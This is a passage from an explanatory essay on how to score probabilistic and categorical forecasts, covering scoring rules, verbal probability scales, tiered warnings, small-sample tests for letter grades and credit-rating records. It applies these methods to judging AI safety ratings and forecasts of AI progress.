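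This doesn't show that Ana is the better forecaster. If Ben's numbers were the true chances, he would average 0.46 on the ranked probability score over many such cases, and Ana would average 0.55. Ana would still score better whenever progress turned out to be rapid.

People who forecast football matches disagree about whether near misses deserve any credit, given that a draw lies between a home win and an away win. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, argues against an influential 2012 paper by Constantinou and Fenton that recommended the ranked probability score. In that paper's most contentious example, the home side wins. One forecast gave a home win 57%, a draw 33% and an away win 10%, and the other gave 60%, 20% and 20%. Constantinou and Fenton preferred the 57% forecast, partly because it would have been more useful to someone betting against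 an away win. That forecast does slightly better on the ranked probability score (0.195 against 0.200, where lower is better), but the 60% forecast does better on both the Brier and logarithmic scores.

Wheatcroft replies that nobody can tell from one result which forecast was better without knowing the true chances. If the true chance of a home win was 90%, a forecast of 90% was better than one of 100%, even though the home side won. In his two simulation experiments, the logarithmic score identified perfect forecasts faster than the other two scores did.

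The point about single results seems clearly right, and it applies to all three scores. The experiments are less relevant to AI, because no expert on AI progress is likely to have perfect probabilities. Wheatcroft himself notes that proper scores often rank imperfect forecasts differently. The choice of score then depends on what people use the forecast for. A government that prepared for moderate progress would presumably have less catching up to do than one that prepared for slow progress, and the ranked probability score suits that case.

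It suits other cases badly. If a regulator will act only when progress is rapid, Ana and Ben gave it equally useful forecasts, and their scores differ only because of a cut-off that doesn't matter to the regulator. The categories may also be unevenly spaced. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) points out that the score treats them as steps of equal size, which is a strong assumption for "slow, moderate, rapid" and an even stronger one for letter grades. Splitting "slow" into "stalled" and "slow" would add another cut-off at the bottom of the scale, so mistakes there would count for more.

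Users can partly address this by choosing a weight for each cut-off before the experts forecast. The score stays proper because an honest forecast still has the best expected score at every cut-off. If the regulator puts all the weight on "rapid or not", Ana and Ben tie at 0.49. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) offers scores for categories that have no single order but are related in other ways, such as different kinds of accident.

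### Murphy's decomposition

An average Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. For yes-or-no events most people use the simpler form (p - y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is half of the Brier score above, which counts the same error once for "yes" and once for "no". Murphy's formula is

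Brier score = reliability - resolution + uncertainty

Reliability and resolution are calculated by grouping cases with the same stated probability. Reliability is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency, averaged over the cases. The name is unfortunate, because a high value means that the probabilities are unreliable. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall base rate, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and the forecaster can't affect it.

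The table below applies the formula to the invented Oslo and Lima panels, where the base rate was 30%. The Oslo panel stated probabilities of 2%, 5% and 11% for three equal groups whose observed frequencies were 10%, 25% and 55%. Its reliability term is (0.08² + 0.20² + 0.44²) / 3 = 0.080, and its resolution is (0.20² + 0.05² + 0.25²) / 3 = 0.035.

| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill score |
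|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo panel | 0.080 | 0.035 | 0.210 | 0.255 | -21% |
| Lima panel | 0 | 0.002 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 1% |
| 30% for every developer | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0% |
| Oslo panel, relabelled 10%, 25% and 55% | 0 | 0.035 | 0.210 | 0.175 | 17% |

The Oslo panel scores worse than someone who knew nothing about the companies and said 30% every time. After relabelling, however, its grades easily score best. A panel with a poor Brier score should therefore look at the terms of the score separately before concluding that its experts know nothing.

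Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms as differences between scores. Reliability is how much relabelling improves the score (0.255 - 0.175 = 0.080), and resolution is how much the relabelled forecast beats the base rate (0.210 - 0.175 = 0.035). The same subtraction works for other scores. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score has such a decomposition, including those for forecasts over several ordered categories.

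The relabelled Oslo score is too favourable because it uses the same 60 cases to correct the probabilities and to test them. The problem gets worse as the groups get smaller. If a panel gave nine companies nine different probabilities, each group would contain one company and have an observed frequency of 0 or 100%. The relabelled forecast would be perfect, and the panel would appear to have the maximum resolution even if it had guessed. Loveday and colleagues use a newer method that merges neighbouring groups whenever a higher stated probability goes with a lower observed frequency. This avoids arbitrary choices about grouping, but nine cases would still be far too few.

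### Skill scores

The last column of the table compares each forecast with a simple alternative:

Skill score = 1 - (score of the forecast / score of the reference forecast)

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 100%, and a negative value means the reference forecast was better. Brier's original paper includes ten real forecasts of rain with an average score of 0.19 on his 0-to-2 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the real forecasts had a skill score of 55%.

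However, nobody knew beforehand that it would rain three times in ten. Brier also tried a reference forecast of 20%, as if it came from long-term records, and it scored slightly worse, at 0.44. The 30% reference for the Oslo and Lima panels also benefits from hindsight. A fairer reference would use only what people knew when the panels issued their grades.

A long-run average can also be too easy to beat when conditions are changing. Siegert scored forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period of warming, using a version of the ranked probability score for continuous quantities. The forecasts had an average error of 0.138°C, compared with 0.215°C for the long-run average and 0.179°C for a simple formula based on the previous summer's temperature. The skill of the forecasts is therefore 36% against the long-run average but only 23% against the formula.

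The same problem is likely to be serious for AI. If capabilities or reported incidents rise every year, an expert who extends the trend will look skilful compared with a reference forecast based on the average of past years. The reference forecast should include the trend, so that experts get credit only for what they add to it.

### When the forecast is a single category

Many forecasters publish only a category, such as a yellow, orange or red weather warning. A missed storm usually does more harm than a false alarm. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) starts from this difference in harm. Its method is called FIRM, for "fixed risk multicategorical".

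Suppose the event has probability p, a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F. Warning has an expected cost of (1 - p) × F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. Warning is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for issuing a warning is a probability of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. FIRM then gives a miss a penalty of 0.9, a false alarm 0.1 and a correct forecast 0. At a probability of 15%, the expected penalty is 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085 for warning and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 for not warning, so the forecaster should warn. At 6%, the expected penalties are 0.094 and 0.054, so the forecaster should not warn.

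A forecaster who follows this rule perfectly will often look wrong, because 85% of the warnings issued at a probability of 15% should be false alarms. To judge a developer's precautionary danger levels, outsiders would therefore need to know how the developer weighs the two errors.

With several tiers, FIRM applies the same test at each boundary and adds up the penalties, which the service weights by the importance of each boundary. In the invented example below, a service warns about cyberattacks, misses are still penalised nine times as heavily as false alarms, and the boundary between amber and red has double weight. The forecaster gives an 80% chance of no serious attack, 14% of a serious one and 6% of an extreme one.

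| Warning issued | Penalty if no serious attack | Penalty if serious | Penalty if extreme | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.288 |
| Amber | 0.1 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.188 |
| Red | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.268 |

Amber is the best choice, although the most likely outcome by far is that nothing serious happens. The general rule is to issue the highest tier for which the probability of that tier or a higher one exceeds the threshold. Here the chance of at least a serious attack is 20%, above the 10% threshold, and the chance of an extreme one is 6%, below it. Changing the weights would change the penalties but not the correct warning.

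Taggart and colleagues tested the method on two years of rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. They penalized misses three times as heavily as false alarms, which gives a threshold of 25%. An automated system would have issued 433 warnings of heavy or very heavy rain and missed 296 of the 524 events. The official forecasts, which meteorologists adjust by hand, would have produced 877 warnings and missed 178. The two had almost the same average penalty, and the difference was not statistically significant. But misses accounted for 87% of the automated system's penalty and only 49% of the official forecasts'.

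The researchers could also see how to improve both. The official forecasts overstated the risk, and issuing warnings only when the stated probability was above 34% would have reduced their penalty by 7%. The automated system understated the risk and did best with a threshold of 16%. Adjusting the thresholds is the same kind of correction as relabelling the Oslo grades.

### Bad targets and easy benchmarks

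Older ways of judging warnings can give forecasters perverse incentives. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology aimed each year to warn of at least 70% of dangerous fire weather and to keep false alarms to no more than 40% of its warnings. Taggart and colleagues point out that a forecaster who was comfortably meeting the first target but missing the second late in the year would do best to warn only when the danger was almost certain. With two categories, forecasters get the best expected result on the Gerrity score, another popular measure, by warning whenever the probability of an event exceeds its base rate. For an event that happens 1% of the time, that could produce many false alarms. Under FIRM, by contrast, forecasters know the penalty for each mistake before they issue a warning.

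Even a good FIRM score needs to be compared with a baseline. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (Loveday and Carroll, 2024) compared Australia's heatwave forecasts for 90 districts with a hypothetical service that never gave a warning, weighting misses and false alarms equally. Over four seasons, the real forecasts scored better than the hypothetical service only at lead times of zero to two days. At longer lead times, they predicted severe heat too often.

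When misses are much worse than false alarms, the tougher benchmark may be a service that always warns. Suppose the Oslo panel must decide which of its 60 developers to warn about, and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so it should warn when the risk exceeds 10%. The panel's own probabilities exceed 10% only for the C developers. Warning about just those developers would miss seven incidents and give nine false alarms, for an average penalty of 0.12. Warning about every developer would give 42 false alarms and no misses, for an average penalty of 0.07. Good discrimination is valuable only if it separates cases on which people should act from cases on which they shouldn't. Even after relabelling, the Oslo grades only match the result of always warning, because the A developers' risk is exactly at the threshold.

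### Categories of likelihood and severity

Sometimes the category is a range of probabilities. The Bureau's thunderstorm outlook uses "nil" for below 10%, "possible" for 10% to 30% and "likely" for 30% upwards. At each boundary, FIRM sets the penalty for a false alarm equal to the boundary's probability, and the penalty for a miss equal to one minus that probability. If both boundaries have equal weight, a storm after "nil" has a penalty of 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6, and a storm after "possible" has a penalty of 0.7. If there is no storm, "possible" has a penalty of 0.1 and "likely" has a penalty of 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. An expert on AI who published such ranges could be scored in the same way without giving a precise probability.

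The Brier score is the limiting case of this method. With a boundary at every probability from 0 to 1, the average penalty is half of (p - y)². Dimitriadis and colleagues plot an equivalent penalty against the threshold, scaled so that the area under the curve is the average Brier score. A forecaster whose curve is lower at every threshold has the better average under any proper score.

How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm may also differ between tiers. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) uses a hypothetical town on a river as an example. At 3 metres a causeway floods, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 50%. At 4 metres a school has to close, and a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 25%. At 6 metres the water cuts off a third of the town, and a miss is four times as bad, so the threshold is 20%.

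Using different probability thresholds for different warning levels can produce awkward results. For example, a 45% chance of exceeding 3 metres and a 25% chance of exceeding 6 metres would justify a red warning but not a yellow one. Taggart and colleagues therefore advise against varying the cost ratio within a single tiered public warning. Taggart and Wilke instead ask forecasters for a separate likelihood at each level of severity, score each judgement and issue the highest warning that any judgement justifies.

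They also define each level as "this severe or worse", which can change whether a service issues a warning. Suppose the service warns when any level has at least a 10% chance. If it considered each level separately, it would not warn a town with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme floods, even though the chance of at least a moderate flood is 27%. It would warn a town with an 11% chance of a moderate flood and no chance of anything worse.

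## What can be tested when the expert gave only a word or a grade?

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology can score a forecast that a thunderstorm is "likely" because it defines "likely" as a chance of 30% or more. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, uses the same word for a chance above 66%. Most experts who call an AI development "likely" don't define the word, and a panel that gives letter grades usually has no probabilities in mind. Outsiders can still test such ratings, but they must either translate them into numbers or use tests that use only the order of the ratings.

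### Putting numbers on words

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official and his colleagues had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

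Kent and a colleague drew up a scale with five steps:

| Phrase | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points either way |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 |

They had started with eleven phrases, but decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. The scale has no phrase for a chance of 15%, and it treats "unlikely" inconsistently: Kent lists it as a synonym for "probably not" (30%) but tells readers it means about 25%. He reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. A developer that "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is saying much the same, and nobody can score that statement as a probability.

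Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that the scale gave language a bogus precision. Kent admitted that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully analysts chose their words. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a CIA survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

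An official scale doesn't solve the problem if readers ignore it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each phrase. One saw the IPCC's own range, and the other saw a narrower one.

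| Phrase | IPCC's definition | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no range, the median reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". The wording may have contributed, since three of the six sentences with these phrases contained a second negative ("very unlikely that... will not continue"). However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase. Overall, 53% of best estimates fell outside the IPCC's definitions when the sentence gave no range, and 41% when it did. The table of definitions helped little, as only 6% of the readers who could consult it gave "very likely" a range entirely above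 90%.

A later survey of about 10,000 people in 24 countries had similar results. According to a news summary, FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people read the phrases as the IPCC intended, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers. Another remedy is to fit the scale to the readers. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) derived a scale designed to maximise agreement about what each phrase means, and it worked better than the IPCC's.

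Even when a word such as "likely" has an official definition, it may not express anyone's belief about how often an event will happen. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) points out that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with two incompatible kinds of statistics. He argues that its likelihood phrases express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis according to some method. If he is right, comparing "likely" with observed frequencies tests a natural reading of the word, but not necessarily what the IPCC claimed.

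### How the translation changes the verdict

Suppose an expert calls 100 events "very likely" and 80 of them happen. By the IPCC's definition the expert is overconfident, because more than 90 should have happened. But a quarter of the Illinois readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, and by their reading the expert is underconfident.

Discrimination is less sensitive to the translation. The AUC depends only on order, so any translation that keeps the phrases in order and doesn't merge them gives the same AUC. But readers don't always agree on the order. When the sentences gave no ranges, 64% of the Illinois readers put at least one pair of phrases in the wrong order.

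If the expert never defined the words, several readers can independently translate them into probabilities. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) tried this in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, with 237 forecast events from 14 political forecasting documents. Readers wrote down the probability they thought the document implied for each event, regardless of their own beliefs. Other people, who hadn't seen the documents, then judged whether each event had happened.

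An American intelligence estimate described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the implied chance of this at 70%, 30% and 50%, and the two people who judged the outcome disagreed about whether it had happened. This was an unusually bad case. Three people read all 14 documents, and on the 201 events for which all three gave a number, the reliability of a single reader was 0.70. The average of three such readers has a reliability of about 0.88, by the formula for averaged raters.

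One reader assigned the forecasts probabilities that averaged 71%, and another's averaged 62%. If 66% of the events had happened, the documents would have overstated the chances according to the first reader's numbers and understated them according to the second's. Averaging the readers' probabilities gives a single figure, but the forecasters may have meant a different one.

Readers' own opinions may also influence how they translate an expert's words into probabilities. One study used this method to compare intelligence reports with a prediction market. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on that study, says that the probabilities readers attributed to the reports correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts. The study may therefore have partly measured how well the readers understood world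 affairs. This would be a serious problem with AI, where a reader who expects rapid progress could easily read the same expectation into an expert's vague sentence.

Vague forecasts are harder to interpret fairly once the outcome is known. Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to remember "fair chance" as a low probability if the event didn't happen and as a high one if it did. Their readers translated the forecasts in 11 of the 14 documents into probabilities after the forecast period was over. Collecting these translations as soon as an expert publishes a vague forecast about AI would be much safer.

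### The Canadian intelligence record

From March 2005 to December 2011, a team of 15 Canadian intelligence analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa avoided this difficulty by attaching numbers to their own forecasts in internal versions of their reports. They used a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10. In one example "very unlikely" stood for 1/10, and in another "almost certain" stood for 9/10. The finished reports contained only the words.

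Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, started with 3,881 judgements from these reports, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The analysts had given numbers for 1,943 of those forecasts, of which 1,562 had a clear outcome. Some smaller exclusions left 1,514. Two outside experts coded the outcomes and agreed on 90% of the 50 cases that both coded.

The forecasts had an AUC of 0.94. Their average Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, was 0.074. Forecasting the base rate every time would have scored 0.240, so the skill score was 69%, although that base rate was known only in hindsight. In Murphy's terms, reliability was 0.016 and resolution 0.182, so the analysts were both well calibrated and good at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

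The forecasts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes fitted a correction that changed 60% to 75% and 75% to 90%, which reduced the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They fitted and tested it on the same forecasts, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it. The correction also changes 90% to 100%, which would be reckless under the logarithmic score.

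The analysts had given no numbers for about 16% of their unconditional forecasts, because words like "could" and "might" were too vague. When Mandel and Barnes repeated the calculation with these forecasts set at 50%, the Brier score rose to 0.097, which is still good. But a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so the recalculation shows only how much the vague forecasts could worsen the overall score, not whether they were informative.

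Vagueness was a bigger problem in a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), in which the researchers themselves translated the words into probabilities. They could translate 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts and had to leave out the other 44%. The translated forecasts again showed very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. The most confident forecasts, those at 5% or below and 95% or above, discriminated less well than the rest, although they should have discriminated best if easy questions explained the good results.

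This record shows that experts who write in words can have well-calibrated probabilities in mind, but not that their readers understood those probabilities. A policymaker who took "very unlikely" to mean 33%, as the median Illinois reader did, would have had a much worse forecast than the one the analyst made. Managers also reviewed the analysts' judgements, and most of the events resolved within about a year, conditions that few AI forecasters share.

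### What coarse categories cost

The best argument for using words instead of numbers is that experts can't make fine distinctions, so numbers would add only false precision. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people gave numerical probabilities on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

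The researchers sorted the numbers into categories like those in intelligence reports and replaced each number with the midpoint of its category. "We judge that" means little more than "more likely than not", so it amounts to a two-category scale. Low, moderate and high confidence make a scale of three, and American intelligence guidelines have seven phrases. The table shows how much rounding worsened the Brier score, as a mean over the questions with the median in brackets.

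| Forecasters | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained people working in groups | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their percentage losses are so large partly because their errors were so small before rounding. If a forecaster says 98% and the event happens, the squared error is 0.0004. With two categories, the 98% becomes 75% and the error becomes 0.0625. The medians better reflect the usual loss, and they still show that the best forecasters lose the most from coarse categories.

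Rounding to seven categories made most people's forecasts only slightly less accurate, so the poets were partly right about ordinary forecasters. Rounding their most extreme forecasts improved the median Brier score by 0.5%, presumably because it made some overconfident forecasts less extreme. But the ability to make finer distinctions wasn't confined to mathematicians. Education and numeracy did not predict it once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill, whereas an hour of training did, and so did working in a team.

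Using words probably loses more accuracy than these figures suggest, because rounding to a midpoint assumes that every reader takes the word to mean that midpoint. But the forecasts were made an average of only 76 days before their questions closed, and experts may not be able to make such fine distinctions about AI five years ahead. The figures also don't measure how much a C+ leaves out, because nobody started with a probability and rounded it to a C+.

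### Three tests for grades

When grades have no agreed numerical meaning, the simplest test is to count the events in each category. Suppose a panel has given each of four grades to 20 developers, and outsiders have chosen which event to count and over what period. The results in this example are invented.

| Grade | Cases | Events | Observed frequency | 95% interval for the true rate | Isotonic fit |
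|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% | 5% |
| B | 20 | 4 | 20% | 6% to 44% | 17.5% |
| C | 20 | 3 | 15% | 3% to 38% | 17.5% |
| D | 20 | 9 | 45% | 23% to 68% | 45% |

The intervals are wide, but the difference between A and D is unlikely to be chance. If the ten events in those two groups had been spread at random among their 40 developers, the A group would have had at most one about 0.4% of the time. The reversal between B and C is easily explained by chance, because if the two grades carried equal risk, B would have at least four of their seven events half the time.

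A rank measure summarises the whole table in one number. There are 17 × 63 = 1,071 pairs of one developer that had the event and one that didn't. The developer with the event had the worse grade in 649 pairs, the same grade in 233 and the better grade in 189. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 765.5 / 1,071 = 0.71. Somers' D instead subtracts the wrongly ordered pairs from the correctly ordered ones:

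Somers' D = (649 - 189) / 1,071 = 0.43

It runs from -1, when every pair is in the wrong order, to 1, when every pair is in the right order. For yes-or-no events it equals twice the AUC minus 1, so it adds no information to the AUC. But it also works when the outcome has several levels, such as no incident, a minor one and a severe one. The calculation then uses every pair of developers whose outcomes differ.

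Rank measures also show what a coarser scale would lose. If the panel had published only "pass" for A to C and "fail" for D, Somers' D would have dropped from 0.43 to 0.35. But rank measures can't show how risky a grade of D is.

Isotonic regression estimates the risk in each category on the assumption that it never falls as the grade gets worse. Of all the sets of rates that satisfy this condition, it picks the one with the smallest squared error. The procedure is easy to do by hand:

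1. Start with the observed frequencies, from the best grade to the worst: 5%, 20%, 15% and 45%.
2. Find a neighbouring pair in which the rate falls. Here it falls from 20% for B to 15% for C.
3. Pool the two groups. B and C together had 7 events in 40 cases, so both get 17.5%.
4. Check the pooled rate against its neighbours, and pool again if necessary. Since 17.5% lies between 5% and 45%, the procedure stops.

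The last step can change earlier results. With four events instead of one, the A developers' rate would have been 20%, above the pooled 17.5%, so all three groups would have merged at 11 events in 60 cases, or 18.3%.

The method can't reveal that grades are reversed, because it rules that out in advance. If the four counts had been 9, 3, 4 and 1, the fitted rate would have been 21.25% for every grade. The method also tends to make useless grades look informative, since it keeps accidental rises and flattens accidental falls. If four equally large groups all have the same true risk, the fitted rates will still rise somewhere about three-quarters of the time. A rising fit is therefore weak evidence that the panel can tell safe developers from dangerous ones.

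### Fitted rates and new cases

The fitted 45% describes what happened to 20 developers graded D. It becomes a forecast if someone records it, applies it to developers whose outcomes are still unknown, and waits for the results.

On the 80 original cases, the fitted rates have an average Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.167 for stating the base rate of 21.25% every time, which gives a skill score of 13%. Suppose the panel then grades 80 new developers, again 20 per grade, and grades A to D have 3, 3, 4 and 6 events. The grades are still in roughly the right order, since D developers have twice as many events as A developers. But on the new cases the old fitted rates score 0.165, which is worse than the 0.160 from ignoring the grades and stating the old base rate every time.

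The 5% and the 45% were both partly due to luck, and the rates in the new cases were closer to the average. With so few cases in each grade, shrinking the fitted rates towards the base rate would usually improve the forecasts.

### How little a few developers can show

Real AI ratings cover far fewer than 80 developers. Suppose the developers graded A have been followed for ten developer-years without an event. If their true yearly rate is p and the years are independent, the chance of seeing no events is (1 - p)¹⁰, which is 5% when p is about 26%. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the yearly rate is therefore about 26%, which is higher than the base rate in the invented table. Getting that limit below 5% would take 59 developer-years without an event.

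Comparing two grades is just as demanding. Suppose developers graded A and developers graded D each have ten developer-years in total, and the A developers have no events. The D developers would need five events for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Two events against none could easily be chance, because two events assigned at random among the 20 developer-years would both fall to D developers 24% of the time.

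A rank correlation uses the whole list of developers at once. Spearman's version takes the difference d between each developer's place in the ranking by grade and its place in the ranking by outcome. With nine developers and no ties,

rank correlation = 1 - Σd² / 120

A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. With nine developers, the correlation must reach about 0.7 to pass a two-sided 5% test. If eight of them are in the right order relative to one another but the ninth is six places too high, the squared rank differences add up to 42 (36 for the misplaced developer and 1 for each of the six it displaces). The correlation is then 1 - 42/120 = 0.65, so one badly misplaced developer can make an otherwise perfect ranking fail. With five developers, only a perfect ranking passes.

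A failed test is poor evidence that grades are useless. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would make the grades quite informative, a study of nine developers would detect it only about one time in five. A passed test can also mislead, because researchers can choose among many events, horizons and ratings. Even if the grades are worthless, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass.

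Using every edition of a rating adds less evidence than grading more developers would. Nine developers graded in four successive years produce 36 grades, but many of these may be near repeats. Anthropic's score on the AI Safety Index barely moved over three editions, and a company tends to keep much of its staff, software and reporting habits from one year to the next. If these caused an incident last year, they may well cause another this year. The second incident would then be partly a repeat of the first and provide less new evidence about whether grades predict incidents.

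A rough formula for the number of independent cases is

n / (1 + (m - 1)r)

where n is the number of rows, m is the number of rows per company and r is the correlation between outcomes at the same company. If r is 0.5, the 36 rows are worth about 14 independent cases. If it is 0.8, they are worth about 11.

The double counting is more obvious when horizons overlap. With a horizon of one year, an incident in March 2026 would count against a company's grades in both the Summer 2025 and the Winter 2025 editions. Different companies aren't fully independent either. A flaw in a tool they all use could cause several incidents in the same week, which would be closer to one event than to several.

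Friedman and colleagues faced the same problem on a much larger scale, because thousands of their forecasts could concern the same question. They treated the question as the unit of analysis, which cut their sample from 888,328 forecasts to 380 questions. For safety grades, the equivalent unit is the company. Further editions of an index can make each company's average grade and incident rate more precise, but with the same nine companies, the rank correlation must still reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

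## What do the records of other rating systems show?

Nine developers are too few to show whether safety grades predict serious incidents. But experts in other fields have graded thousands of companies, banks and medical findings, and researchers have compared many of those grades with what happened afterwards. The grades' predictive accuracy ranged from very good to barely better than chance.

### Credit ratings

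A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. S&P's scale runs from AAA, the best, down to C for borrowers that have not yet defaulted, and ratings of BBB- or better count as "investment grade". S&P presents its ratings as a rank order of default risk, which is a claim about discrimination. It also publishes each grade's default rate every year. The rates below come from S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025), whose data go back to 1981.

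| Grade | Average yearly default rate | Lowest year | Highest year | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.38% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.38% | 0.00% | 0.22% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.99% | 0.00% | 0.55% |
| BB | 0.56% | 0.00% | 4.24% | 0.20% | 0.76% |
| B | 2.93% | 0.25% | 13.84% | 0.25% | 10.87% |
| CCC to C | 26.12% | 0.00% | 49.46% | 15.24% | 49.46% |

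Each company rated on 1 January counts as one case for that year. The yearly totals come to about 196,500 cases and 2,957 defaults, and only 91 of the defaulters began the year with an investment-grade rating. The steps between grades are very unequal. The average default rate nearly triples from A to BBB and rises ninefold from B to the lowest category. Anyone who averaged the letters as if they were evenly spaced would badly misjudge the risk.

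S&P measures discrimination with the Gini ratio, which others call the accuracy ratio. To calculate it, S&P starts with the worst-rated companies and works upwards, plotting the cumulative share of defaulters against the cumulative share of companies. In S&P's example, if the lowest category contains 10% of companies and 50% of defaulters, the first point is (10, 50). Random ratings would give a diagonal line. The ratio is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the same area for a perfect ranking.

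In the invented Oslo panel, C developers were a third of the total and had 61% of the incidents, while B and C developers together were two-thirds and had 89%. The area between this curve and the diagonal is 0.167. A perfect ranking would have put all 18 incidents among the worst-graded 30% of developers, which gives an area of 0.35. The accuracy ratio is therefore 0.167 / 0.35 = 0.48. This equals Somers' D, which is 2 × AUC − 1, with an AUC of 0.74.

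S&P's accuracy ratio averages 83% over one year, 75% over three, 72% over five and 69% over seven. These correspond to AUCs of 0.91, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.85. The one-year figure is high partly because S&P downgrades companies shortly before they default. The median defaulter was rated B+ seven years before default, B- nine months before and CCC about a month before. A grade that experts revise as trouble develops will look better over short horizons than one they don't revise.

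Default is a fairly clear event, but S&P still needs conventions to count it. In 2024, 59% of the defaults were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling borrower persuades its lenders to accept materially less than it promised them. S&P also treats a company that emerges from default as a new one, so the cinema chain AMC Entertainment appears three times in the list of defaults for 2024. The fact that a company defaulted also doesn't show how much its investors lost. *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings* (Sheridan, 2026) describes an Australian lender that defaulted in 2018. Its secured bondholders recovered all of their capital, and its unsecured bondholders recovered about 34%.

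### The same grade in good years and bad ones

Companies that S&P rated B defaulted at a rate of 0.25% in 2007 and 10.87% in 2009, more than forty times as often. In a recession, sales fall and credit becomes scarce for most companies at once, so a weak company is more likely to default even if its position relative to other companies hasn't changed. To keep the rate for B steady, S&P would have had to downgrade huge numbers of companies before they defaulted. It downgraded 19% of all rated companies in 2009, the highest share in its record, but that was far too few.

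The swings in the yearly default rate are much too large to be due to chance. If 1,000 companies each had an independent 2.93% chance of default, the yearly rate would fall between about 1.9% and 4.0% in 95% of years. The actual rate for B was outside that range in at least 20 of the 25 years from 2000 to 2024. Defaults by companies in the same economy are not independent, and the 196,500 cases include only a few recessions.

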